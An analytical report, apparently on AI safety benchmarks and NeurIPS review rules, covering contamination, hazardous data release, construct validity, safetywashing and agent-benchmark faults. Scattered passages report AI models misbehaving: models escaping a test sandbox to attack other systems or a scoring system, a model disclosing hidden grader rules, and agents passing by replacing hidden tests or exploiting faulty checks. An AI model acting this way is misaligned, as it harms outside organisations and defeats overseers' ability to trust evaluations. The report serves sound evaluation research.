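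Agent tests can leak too. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, programs check the agent's work against rules that the agent does not see. One task asks for a harmonised chorale without giving vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave all four ranges from the hidden check. While solving tasks normally, the model mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in 1 of 63. Several of the track's agent benchmarks also use checking programs, which their authors have to publish.

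None of those 20 benchmarks measures safety, but a similar problem has turned up in a dangerous-capability test. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) reports that the research group Transluce found Claude 3.5 was solving broken capture-the-flag tasks because it had memorised the answers.

Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is in a capability test, but contamination can make it look safer than it is in a refusal test. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse the 313 published StrongREJECT requests will improve its score, even if it still answers similar requests that are worded differently. Overstating safety is probably the worse error, because a false alarm usually leads to more testing, while a falsely good result may lead to a release.

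### What a private hold-out set leaves open

Keeping items private stops only one kind of leak. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the remedies that fail to stop it:

| Type | How the model gets the answer | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test items, or rewordings of them, are in its training data | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | Its training data include the documents from which the authors wrote the items | Control the sources, or write items that combine several |
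| Temporal | It has already learned the outcome it is supposed to predict | Ask about things still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | It knows the pattern of the items well enough to skip the reasoning | Change names and numbers, and compare scores |
| Acquired | It finds the answer during the test | Isolate the model and read the record of what it did |

Derivative contamination is common in cybersecurity, where the right answer often comes from a published report, as with BountyBench's bugs.

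Models with web access can find answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on six medical benchmarks. On the most affected benchmark, the main agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. On a sample of 100 questions from another benchmark, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. The effect on overall scores was small, at most about 4%, presumably because the agents could have answered many of these questions anyway.

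Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models being tested for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, and one incident is little evidence of how often this happens. Still, benchmark authors can't guarantee clean results when they release a test, since contamination may depend on the run. The track's Croissant file describes the dataset and cannot record what happens in a later run, so testers have to report that with each score.

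### Hazardous and abusive items

Publishing some safety test items could harm people, whereas a leaked mathematics problem damages only the benchmark. For example, a team testing whether a filter catches attempts to groom children needs realistic examples, and publishing them might help an abuser or distress other readers.

The reviewer guidelines give a similar example for ethics review, a child-safety dataset that seems to lack appropriate gated access. NeurIPS evidently expects a gate here, so the exception is not limited to medical data. But NeurIPS doesn't specify what kind of gate would be appropriate.

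PhysioNet is a poor model for sharing abusive or dangerous content. It teaches researchers to handle patients' records carefully, which works if the main danger is carelessness, but someone looking for harmful content would be willing to take a course and tick a box. Limiting access to staff of known laboratories might keep that person out, but the data would then not be open to a large section of the public, as the rule requires. The rule therefore protects data against careless users much better than against malicious ones.

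By contrast, the conference's general ethics code asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards for controlled use, and to protect more sensitive data more strongly. Vanschoren and colleagues justify the Responsible AI fields partly as a way to reduce misuse, but the fields don't resolve this conflict, because a warning may stop a well-meaning researcher from using a dataset for the wrong purpose but won't deter a criminal.

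### Proxy questions

The team behind WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tried to publish a test of hazardous knowledge without publishing the hazard. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that developers' private tests were holding back research on reducing the risk. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of more than $200,000. (The number differs between versions.)

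The questions test knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Some concern an earlier step, such as published research on making pathogens more transmissible, while others cover a neighbouring topic or one component of a weapon. A model that lacks all this knowledge probably can't help much with an attack. But Li and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove a model unsafe, because it may still be unable to put the steps together.

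The team filtered the questions in several steps. It immediately dropped any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Finally, the team assessed the whole set against US export controls with help from outside lawyers. Few academic groups could afford this much expert and legal review.

Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private set to test whether the public questions were a good substitute for them. They tested two models before and after "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut the accuracy of one model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes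 from two models and from questions in the same format.

The multiple-choice format turned out to be a weakness. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest answer was correct in 42% of the biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested three models on the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on 405 of 1,273 items (32%). With independent random guessing, all three would have been right on about 20. Some of these items may still test knowledge, since a model that knows the subject can sometimes recognise a true statement without the question. But a high score depends partly on skill at multiple-choice tests.

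The 122 private questions could not have exposed this flaw if they had the same giveaways. Outsiders found it because the other questions were public, and the second team could then publish a stricter subset of 868 questions. WMDP would probably meet the track's 2026 release rules, because the public questions are clearly the main contribution.

### Markers, partial release and private servers

The easiest protection against contamination is a marker, often called a canary string, which is a unique sequence of characters that authors put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can then remove any document that contains it from their training data. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. Several leading models have since reproduced the BIG-bench marker, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude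 Opus 4.5. Google searches for the test questions themselves instead of filtering by marker, which should also catch copies without one. A model that reproduces a marker may not have trained on the test items, because people also quote the marker in discussions that contain none of them.

Markers can also help detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same marker in its public repository and on every unpublished item. If a model reproduces the marker and its developer never had access to the repository, the private items must have leaked. But almost any developer that collects text from the web might have copied the repository, so the marker will rarely show whether the private items leaked. Separate markers for the public and private parts would be more informative.

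Partial release gives stronger evidence. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical safety, released 30% of its cases and kept 70% private. It also built two systems that exploited the public cases, to see what cheating would look like. One of them had those cases and the experts' recommendations added to its prompt. Both systems were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models it evaluated showed this pattern.

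The comparison needs many items. Suppose the researchers in the earlier invented example kept 100 of their 300 harmful prompts private, and a chatbot refused about 90% of both parts. The standard error of the gap would be the square root of 0.09/200 + 0.09/100, or about 3.7 percentage points, and the 95% margin would be about 7 points. The researchers could easily miss a leak that raised the public score by five points. Keeping more prompts private would help at first, but it would make it harder to argue that the public part was the main contribution. *First, do NOHARM* reports its main results on a set that is 70% private, so it might fail that condition.

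Evaluators can also keep all the test items private and run the models themselves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this with 17 benchmarks and had published reports on 78 models by December 2026. The company publishes its methods, results and chart data but withholds the items to keep them out of training data. For example, it reports that a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. It has run this test and a biological equivalent on 54 models, and the NeurIPS track has published very little in either area.

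Readers have to trust Gray Swan's judgment that the requests are realistic and the scoring is sound, and the choice of scoring rule alone can change a success rate severalfold. The items also can't be kept completely secret, because an evaluator testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers has to send them there and trust the developer not to train on them.

### Which safety evaluations fit the rules

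| Kind of evaluation | Fit with the 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| Robustness of image classifiers, social bias, excessive refusal | Good |
| Refusal of harmful requests, published without answers | Good, but authors need to replace items as models train on them |
| Agents in simulated workplaces | Good, with public code |
| Exploiting known software flaws | Good once the flaws have been repaired |
| Hazardous knowledge of biology or chemistry | Possible with filtered proxy questions |
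| Abusive material, such as child-safety data | Possible if a suitable established gate exists |
| Tasks that would themselves help someone build a weapon | In effect excluded |
| Benchmarks with only private items | In effect excluded |

Most of the safety work the track has published falls into the first four rows. The last two rows include some of the tests that matter most for catastrophic risks. Excluding weapons tasks is reasonable, since no conference should want them in a public repository. Excluding fully private benchmarks is more debatable, because some contain nothing hazardous and are private only to prevent contamination. But if NeurIPS accepted them, reviewers would have to recommend papers whose central evidence nobody else could check.

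The rules may have contributed to the track's lack of biology and chemistry tests, but they can't be the whole explanation, because WMDP was released publicly and was still published elsewhere.

### Papers without code

Research about safety tests has become easier to publish because NeurIPS no longer requires code for analytical papers that reviewers can assess without it. Using public data, a team could show that models can answer WMDP questions from the answer options alone, or that a common scoring rule exaggerates how well attacks work. The team would have no new dataset to host, and NeurIPS now counts such criticism as a contribution in its own right.

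The exemption helps a team with a secret set of dangerous biology questions much less. The team could withhold its code, but the questions are new data, and the data rules have no matching exemption. It might present its scoring method as the contribution and the questions only as an illustration, which the rules don't clearly forbid. It would then have to convince reviewers with the method alone. For audits and replications submitted without code, NeurIPS tells reviewers that the claims "must be independently verifiable", and nobody outside the team can verify a score on questions they can't see. The team could still publish its method by demonstrating it on harmless public questions and leaving out the results on the dangerous ones.

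## Does review catch safety benchmarks that do not measure safety?

A benchmark can have working files and full documentation and still fail to measure safety. Several large studies have found signs of this problem in peer-reviewed benchmarks, including some from the track. None compared accepted papers with rejected ones, so the studies show that weak benchmarks can pass review but not how often reviewers reject them.

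A safety benchmark that does not measure safety lacks construct validity. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers need tests for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They divide a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task, the scoring metric, and the claim based on the score.

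Suppose a team claims to measure how well chatbots protect people's privacy. It asks each chatbot for the home addresses of 200 private individuals and counts an answer as safe if it contains the words "I can't help". One chatbot refuses every request but will guess a stranger's illness from his shopping list, so the task covers too little of privacy. Another answers "I can't help, but you could try 14 Mill Lane", which the metric counts as safe. A third invents addresses and scores badly, although it has exposed nobody.

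Psychologists also check a test by comparing it with other tests. A privacy benchmark should rank chatbots in roughly the same order as other privacy benchmarks do (convergent validity), and its ranking should match those from tests of something else, such as mathematics, less closely (discriminant validity).

### Surveys of published benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and three conferences on language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model and then human readers cut these to 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed list of questions about them.

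Nearly every paper had a weakness. Researchers defined the property they were measuring in 78% of the papers, but about half of the definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were open to dispute. They offered evidence of construct validity in 53%, compared models with people in 32%, and used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16%. They also reused items from older benchmarks in 43%. Reuse can carry over faults, such as AdvBench's many prompts about bombs.

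Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the percentages apply more to language-model testing in general than to safety testing. The experts' judgements were also only moderately consistent. Two experts read each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These experts had a written codebook and were judging what a benchmark paper contains, so conference reviewers without a codebook will probably agree less on whether the paper's test is valid.

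*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. It presents its counts as rough trends.

| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only for known risks, defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Scores mainly or only by pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated single exchanges instead of conversations | 143 | 68% |
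| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Some of these features are faults only if the authors claim too much. A test of known jailbreaks is a valid measure of resistance to those jailbreaks. Pass-or-fail scoring is harder to defend when the items differ greatly in severity, because a chatbot that explains how to make a stink bomb loses as many points as one that explains how to make a nerve agent.

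Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies for proxies. Researchers first turn an idea such as toxicity into a set of prompts, and then turn the answers into a number. Nobody has usually checked how that number relates to harm, so halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users. As a partial remedy, they suggest weighting failures by how often people make such requests:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

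The paper applies this method to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which make up about 0.05% of real queries. Multiplying the share it did not refuse by the share of queries gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 query in 100,000. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which make up 5.93% of queries, so the estimate is about 900 in 100,000. (The paper prints 120 for sexual content and 1,150 for violence, but its formula gives about 900 and 150.) The refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content look fairly similar, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of several hundred.

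The remedy has its own validity problem. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model gave inadequate answers equally often in scenarios about suicide attempts (12.5%). But they estimated that the OpenAI model's potential harm was about 14 times the other's, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health authority might want that figure, but a ranking based on it would reflect the models' popularity as well as their safety.

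*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) draws 46 good practices from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 people who build, use or rely on benchmarks. At least two of the researchers scored each of 24 benchmarks against these practices, giving 15 points for fully meeting one, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it and 0 otherwise. The average was 10.8 for design and 10.1 for documentation, but only 6.2 for implementation. For 14 of the 24, the developers had neither run the same model several times nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. For 17, they had provided no easy way to reproduce the published results.

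A high score on this list is not evidence of construct validity. Reuel and colleagues say that judging validity would need experts in each subject and was beyond their scope. Their list also gives credit for acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue, so the totals are not an independent check on peer review.

BetterBench gave GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, an overall quality score of 11.0, twice that of the popular knowledge test MMLU. GPQA was meant to help people learn to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, which is a safety aim. But its scores closely follow general ability, so a developer could raise them just by building a more knowledgeable model.

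### Testing whether a safety score follows capability

The evidence about GPQA comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They use the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for passing off improvements in general capability as improvements in safety. Their method is a large-scale check of discriminant validity:

1. Collect the scores of many models on several capability tests. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
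2. Standardise each test by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, so that tests with a wide spread of scores don't dominate.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models. This is the first principal component, and each model's value on it is its capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
4. Turn every safety score so that higher means safer, rank the models by capability and by safety, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
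5. Read a high correlation as a sign that the safety test mostly tracks capability.

Take five invented models, two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 35 | 60% |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 52 | 80% |
| C | 60 | 10 | −1.0 | 45 | 90% |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 50 | 55% |
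| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 75 | 70% |

Both capability tests have a standard deviation of about 14.1. Model A is 20 points below the mean in knowledge and 10 below in maths, which standardise to −1.41 and −0.71. The first principal component of two positively correlated, standardised tests always weights them equally, at 1/√2 or about 0.71 each. Model A's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.41 − 0.71), or −1.5.

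The rank correlation, known as Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. From weakest to strongest, the capability order is A, C, B, D, E. The quiz gives A, C, D, B, E. Only B and D have swapped places, each by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For jailbreaks the order from least to most resistant is D, A, E, B, C. Here Σd² is 24 and ρ is −0.2. By this method the quiz looks like another capability test, while resistance to jailbreaks looks like something separate.

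Five models are too few for a real study. Even with 26 models, two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation of 0.2 in either direction, and occasionally 0.4. The uncertainty is probably greater because several of the models belong to the same families. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low, and their capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
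|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Supervision of more knowledgeable systems | 0.78 |
| AdvGLUE | Robustness to misleading wording | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same, with stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to harmful requests | −0.31 |
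| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are strongly correlated with capability. WMDP has the strongest correlation in the table, but it is negative because more capable models know more about hazardous biology and are therefore scored as less safe. Developers can't improve that score by making a model more capable in general, so Ren and colleagues don't regard the benchmark as prone to safetywashing.

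The track published the benchmarks in both rows for altered text, AdvGLUE in 2021 and AdvGLUE++ in 2023 as part of DecodingTrust. The original, unaltered language tasks behind both already correlated with capability at 0.62. The alterations in AdvGLUE therefore did little to make it a separate test of robustness, at least for these models. It may have been one originally, since its attacks targeted much older models. Reviewers in 2021 could not have run this check on chat models that did not exist yet.

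A scoring rule can also make a safety benchmark correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model gives every answer a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time, while another gives every answer 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09, and the second has 0.24. The difference comes entirely from accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and calibration when they measured calibration by the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they used a measure that leaves out the accuracy term.

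### Can a safety property improve with capability and still matter?

A benchmark can clearly measure safety even if its scores closely follow general ability. For example, a more capable chatbot is more likely to tell a parent the right dose of medicine for a baby, but a test of its dosing answers still measures safety because a wrong dose is dangerous. A hospital choosing a chatbot should want that test, and it won't care whether a good score came from safety research or a bigger model.

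A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a test fails to measure safety. It is much better evidence against the claim that a rise in the score shows progress in safety research beyond what would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They write that a property that really rises with capability will probably improve in later models, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that won't go away by themselves. In the post *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, they defend the correlation as a starting point for working out which properties more capable systems will have, but allow that a highly correlated benchmark may miss the ways in which safety and capability could diverge.

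The prediction about later models is based on past models, and developers may have given the newer, more capable ones more safety training as well. If so, part of the correlation comes from that training, and a developer who stopped it could not rely on capability alone to keep the score high.

Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the effect. If the five invented models had scored 70, 73, 71, 72 and 74 on the truthfulness quiz, the correlation would still be 0.9. But the strongest model would beat the weakest by only four points, so the effect of a safety method that added ten would be easy to see. Ren and colleagues recognise this in part, since they describe the benchmarks most open to misuse as those with both a high correlation and a steep slope.

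Low correlations also need careful interpretation. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero and would easily pass the check. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The privacy benchmark with the 200 addresses might do well on their measure and still be useless.

### Swapping the prompts and the scorers

If two benchmarks measure the same kind of harm, they should give similar results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this with five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies. Two, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, were published in the track. The other three are HarmEval, HEx-PHI and ForbiddenQuestions.

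They separated each of the five benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. They then scored the answers to every set of prompts with every scorer, for 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three versions altered to refuse less, and six that other developers had trained further, some for medicine or finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any difference between scorers on one set of prompts came from the judging.

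The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which counts almost any reply as a failure, rated 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when they changed the scorer and 0.099 when they changed the prompts. Scorers mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. The near-useless ForbiddenQuestions scorer may also have widened the gap. Each scorer combines a judge model, instructions and a threshold, so the experiment cannot show which of these accounted for most of the effect.

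The track's two benchmarks, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, did comparatively well. Scorers agreed more about answers to their prompts than about answers to the other benchmarks' prompts, probably because theirs were specific requests that a text answer could fulfil. The JailbreakBench scorer also varied least across prompts, partly because it is strict, and a scorer that flags few answers has less room to vary. The StrongREJECT scorer varied most of the four that could usefully distinguish between models, although it had closely matched human ratings in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Neither consistency across prompts nor agreement with one group of raters is enough to establish that a scorer is valid.

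Rankings were stable at the top and bottom. Gemma-2, the safest model overall, stayed among the top three for safety in every combination, and two of the models altered to refuse less stayed near the bottom. In the middle, one finance model moved across nine of the 13 places. When a company compares two mid-ranked models, which one ranks as safer could depend on the benchmark it chooses.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked convergent validity for each type of harm. They compared the agreement between different benchmarks on the same type of harm with the agreement between a single benchmark's results on different types.

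| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

(The figures are average rank correlations between models' scores.)

A model's rank for one type of harm should agree more closely with its rank for the same type on other benchmarks than with its ranks for other types on the same benchmark. This was true for only four of the ten types the researchers examined, always by a small margin. For privacy, the opposite was true. The researchers matched the types by name, so two benchmarks may have used "privacy" for quite different things. That would explain the low agreement, but it is still a problem because a reader who sees two privacy scores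 will assume they measure the same property.

Much of the disagreement came from borderline answers. If someone asks how data breaches expose private information, one scorer penalises a substantial explanation, while another penalises only instructions that a criminal could follow. Researchers can defend either choice, but they need to report which one they made.

### Agents that pass without doing the task

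Tests of agents avoid some of these disputes because a program can check what the agent did, but the checks can still be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the errors into two kinds. A task is faulty if an agent can complete it without the ability being tested, or can't complete it despite having that ability. Scoring is faulty if the program marks a failed attempt as a success or a successful one as a failure.

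Researchers developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faulty tasks, seven had faulty scoring, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The sample isn't random, because the researchers picked benchmarks that AI companies use or that had won awards, but it shows that a benchmark's popularity is little assurance of its quality.

The simplest fault was in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the records unchanged. An agent that returned empty answers therefore passed all of these tasks, and its 38% score was higher than that of an agent built on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming work, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by replacing the hidden tests with one that always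 passes.

Safety tests are especially vulnerable to agents that score well by doing nothing, because safe behaviour often means not acting. AgentDojo closes this loophole by scoring whether an agent completes the user's task separately from whether the attack succeeds.

Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, a dangerous-capability test in which agents attack websites with real security flaws. Some attacks extract information from a database by making it pause whenever a guess is correct and timing the response. The original test counted these attacks as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not run it. Agents could pass by including the command anywhere, which overstated their success by about 33 percentage points. A second error let agents reach a forbidden server by a shortcut, and fixing it lowered success rates by a further 10%.

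Both errors made agents look more dangerous than they were. Similar mistakes in a test of refusals or resistance to attack would make agents look safer than they are. The repair took a lot of work. The team ran repeated mock attacks, noticed that agents passed one part suspiciously often, and had cybersecurity experts confirm the results. The first author had led the work on CVE-Bench, so the team knew the code far better than a conference reviewer would.

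### What the studies show about the track

Most of this evidence is about published benchmarks in general. The percentages from Bean and colleagues cover six conferences, those from Yu and colleagues cover 210 benchmarks from many sources, and the BetterBench averages cover 24 widely used ones. These figures cannot show whether the track's reviewers are better or worse than anyone else's. Two of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, BIRD and OSWorld, appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings, but neither is a safety test.

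The direct evidence covers only a few of the track's tests. In the models that Ren and colleagues examined, scores on AdvGLUE and, less clearly, AdvGLUE++ correlated with capability. So did scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, both from a 2023 track paper, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.62. Ren and colleagues included these two as alignment tests because they rate how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT held up better in some respects than the other benchmarks in the crossed evaluation, though their results still depended on the scorer. These tests are too few to show how often the track accepts an invalid one. Winata and colleagues' comparison of accepted and rejected submissions comes closest to testing review itself, but it dealt mainly with documentation.

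The track has been willing to publish criticism of benchmarks, including tests from its own papers. In its first year it accepted *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, in which Raji and colleagues objected to the habit of drawing sweeping conclusions from narrow tests. BetterBench and the paper by Bean and colleagues both took their definitions of a benchmark from it. In 2024 the track published BetterBench and the safetywashing paper, in which Ren and colleagues found fault with tests from several earlier track papers.

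Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. NeurIPS does not require this, although its 2026 form does ask for evidence that a dataset measures the intended concept. Raji and colleagues' paper, published in the track's first year, doesn't seem to have changed general practice quickly either. Nearly half of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, most of them from later years, offered no evidence of validity.

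### What reviewers could catch under the 2026 rules

The requirement to state evaluative claims should help most when those claims are too broad. A reviewer of the invented refusal benchmark could have seen from the paper alone that testing single messages in English doesn't measure "the safety of chatbots". Reviewers could also see from a paper that it lacks a definition, leaves gaps in coverage unlisted, or ranks models on differences too small to mean anything. These faults are common among the surveyed benchmarks, so catching them would help a lot even if reviewers caught nothing else.

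Other faults show up only if someone does extra work, but often not much of it:

| Possible fault | Check | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| The score mostly follows capability | Correlate it with existing capability scores for the same models | The authors, quickly if they tested enough models |
| The result depends on the scorer | Score the saved answers again with a second judge | The authors, at modest cost |
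| An idle agent passes | Run an agent that does nothing | The authors, or a reviewer with working code |
| The program accepts false successes | Inspect the code and try to cheat | Someone with expertise and several days |
| The score has no known link to real harm | Compare it with what happens in use | Usually nobody at the time of submission |

A reviewer can ask for any of the first three during the discussion, and the authors may be able to provide them in the five days they have to reply. NeurIPS would get them more reliably by asking at submission. A reviewer may not think to ask for the idle agent's score, and authors who have found that it is 38% have little reason to report it.

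Most reviewers cannot do the fourth check. They have about four weeks, no payment for specialist testing, and sometimes no background in the subject. Some respondents to the 2025 survey had not opened the dataset. Such a reviewer can learn from an evaluative claim what the program should detect, but the claim doesn't show that the program searches a log for the wrong thing.

The problem in the last row limits the research as much as the reviewing. Developers hold most of the records of how people use their models, and many harms leave no record. Reviewers can't supply the missing evidence, though they can insist that authors don't present a refusal rate as a rate of harm.

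A test can also lose its validity after review. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and describes how, with both benchmarks and training rewards, a measure can improve without the property behind it improving once developers optimise for that measure. A claim that was accurate at review may therefore be false for models later tuned to the test.

Authors also do not control what others claim about their benchmarks. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose text makes the correct answer clear, as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Scores on the clear questions follow capability closely, with a correlation of 0.77. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported these scores as a safety result. The 2026 rules would have required the BBQ paper to state the purpose of the clear questions, which it already did.

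## What happens to a safety benchmark after acceptance?

NeurIPS can remove an accepted paper if its data are not public by the camera-ready deadline. After that, it relies on the authors to keep their work usable. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found a maintenance policy in only about half of the track's early dataset papers. The rules set no date for a second inspection and no penalty for authors who later let their code break.

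Public hosting usually keeps the data online, but most benchmarks also need code to send the prompts to a model and score the answers. This code depends on other people's software, so it can stop working even if the data haven't changed. The automated report at submission doesn't run this code.

### Does the code run?

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code of 31 safety benchmarks for language models. The benchmarks date from November 2022 to November 2024 and cover jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). They come from many venues and include the track's JailbreakBench.

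Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently tested each repository. They followed the authors' instructions, tried to run the example script, and gave up if it still didn't work after four hours. When their results differed, the study counted the better one.

| Result | Benchmarks, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Ran as supplied | 12 |
| Ran after the testers made changes | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
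| Repository without code | 3 |
| No public repository | 4 |

(The paper gives percentages, and the counts follow from them.)

The paper reports that only 39% of the benchmarks (12 of 31) ran without modification, but the 31 include seven with no code to test. Of the 24 that had code, half ran as supplied. The paper also says that 61% of the repositories need modifications, which is too high because it counts the seven with no code. The most common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that did not exist on the testers' machine.

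Setting up and running an example took about two hours on average. Chu and colleagues also surveyed 42 researchers who had worked on language model safety, and 32 said they would normally spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository was usable. Many potential users would therefore probably give up on a benchmark that two testers eventually got working.

Repairs can also make results less comparable. In late 2023, OpenAI changed the commands in the software library that researchers use to access its models. Of the 27 public repositories, 21 use this library, and six of those either mix old and new commands or use the old ones without specifying which version of the library they need. One of the two testers fixed such failures by rewriting the commands, while the other added code to make the old ones work. Two teams could easily make these different repairs and both report using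 the same benchmark. Chu and colleagues didn't measure whether the two repairs led to different safety scores, so this risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

They also compared the repositories with those of 382 other papers on the same three topics, using software that checks code for errors, complexity and style. Of the benchmark papers, 87% had a public repository, compared with 44% of the others. Benchmark code averaged 5.9 out of 10 on a standard check, compared with 5.2 for the other papers, and was updated about twice as often. Poor code is therefore a problem throughout this area of research, though less so for benchmarks than for other papers.

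Chu and colleagues blame incentives, writing that peer review and citation counts do not assess the quality of a paper's code. Their data fit this explanation, since benchmarks published at leading conferences had about the same code scores as unpublished ones. But the study ended before 2025, when the track began to require executable code at submission, so it can't show whether that rule helped. NeurIPS relaxed the rule in 2026.

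### Warnings that stay in the paper

The JailbreakBench paper discusses ethics, but its repositories had no warning about responsible use and no access control. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 answers to jailbreak attempts in the public files, 940 of them marked as successful. These include phishing instructions and defamatory articles. Only 6% of the 31 benchmarks had suitable ethical guidance in their repositories.

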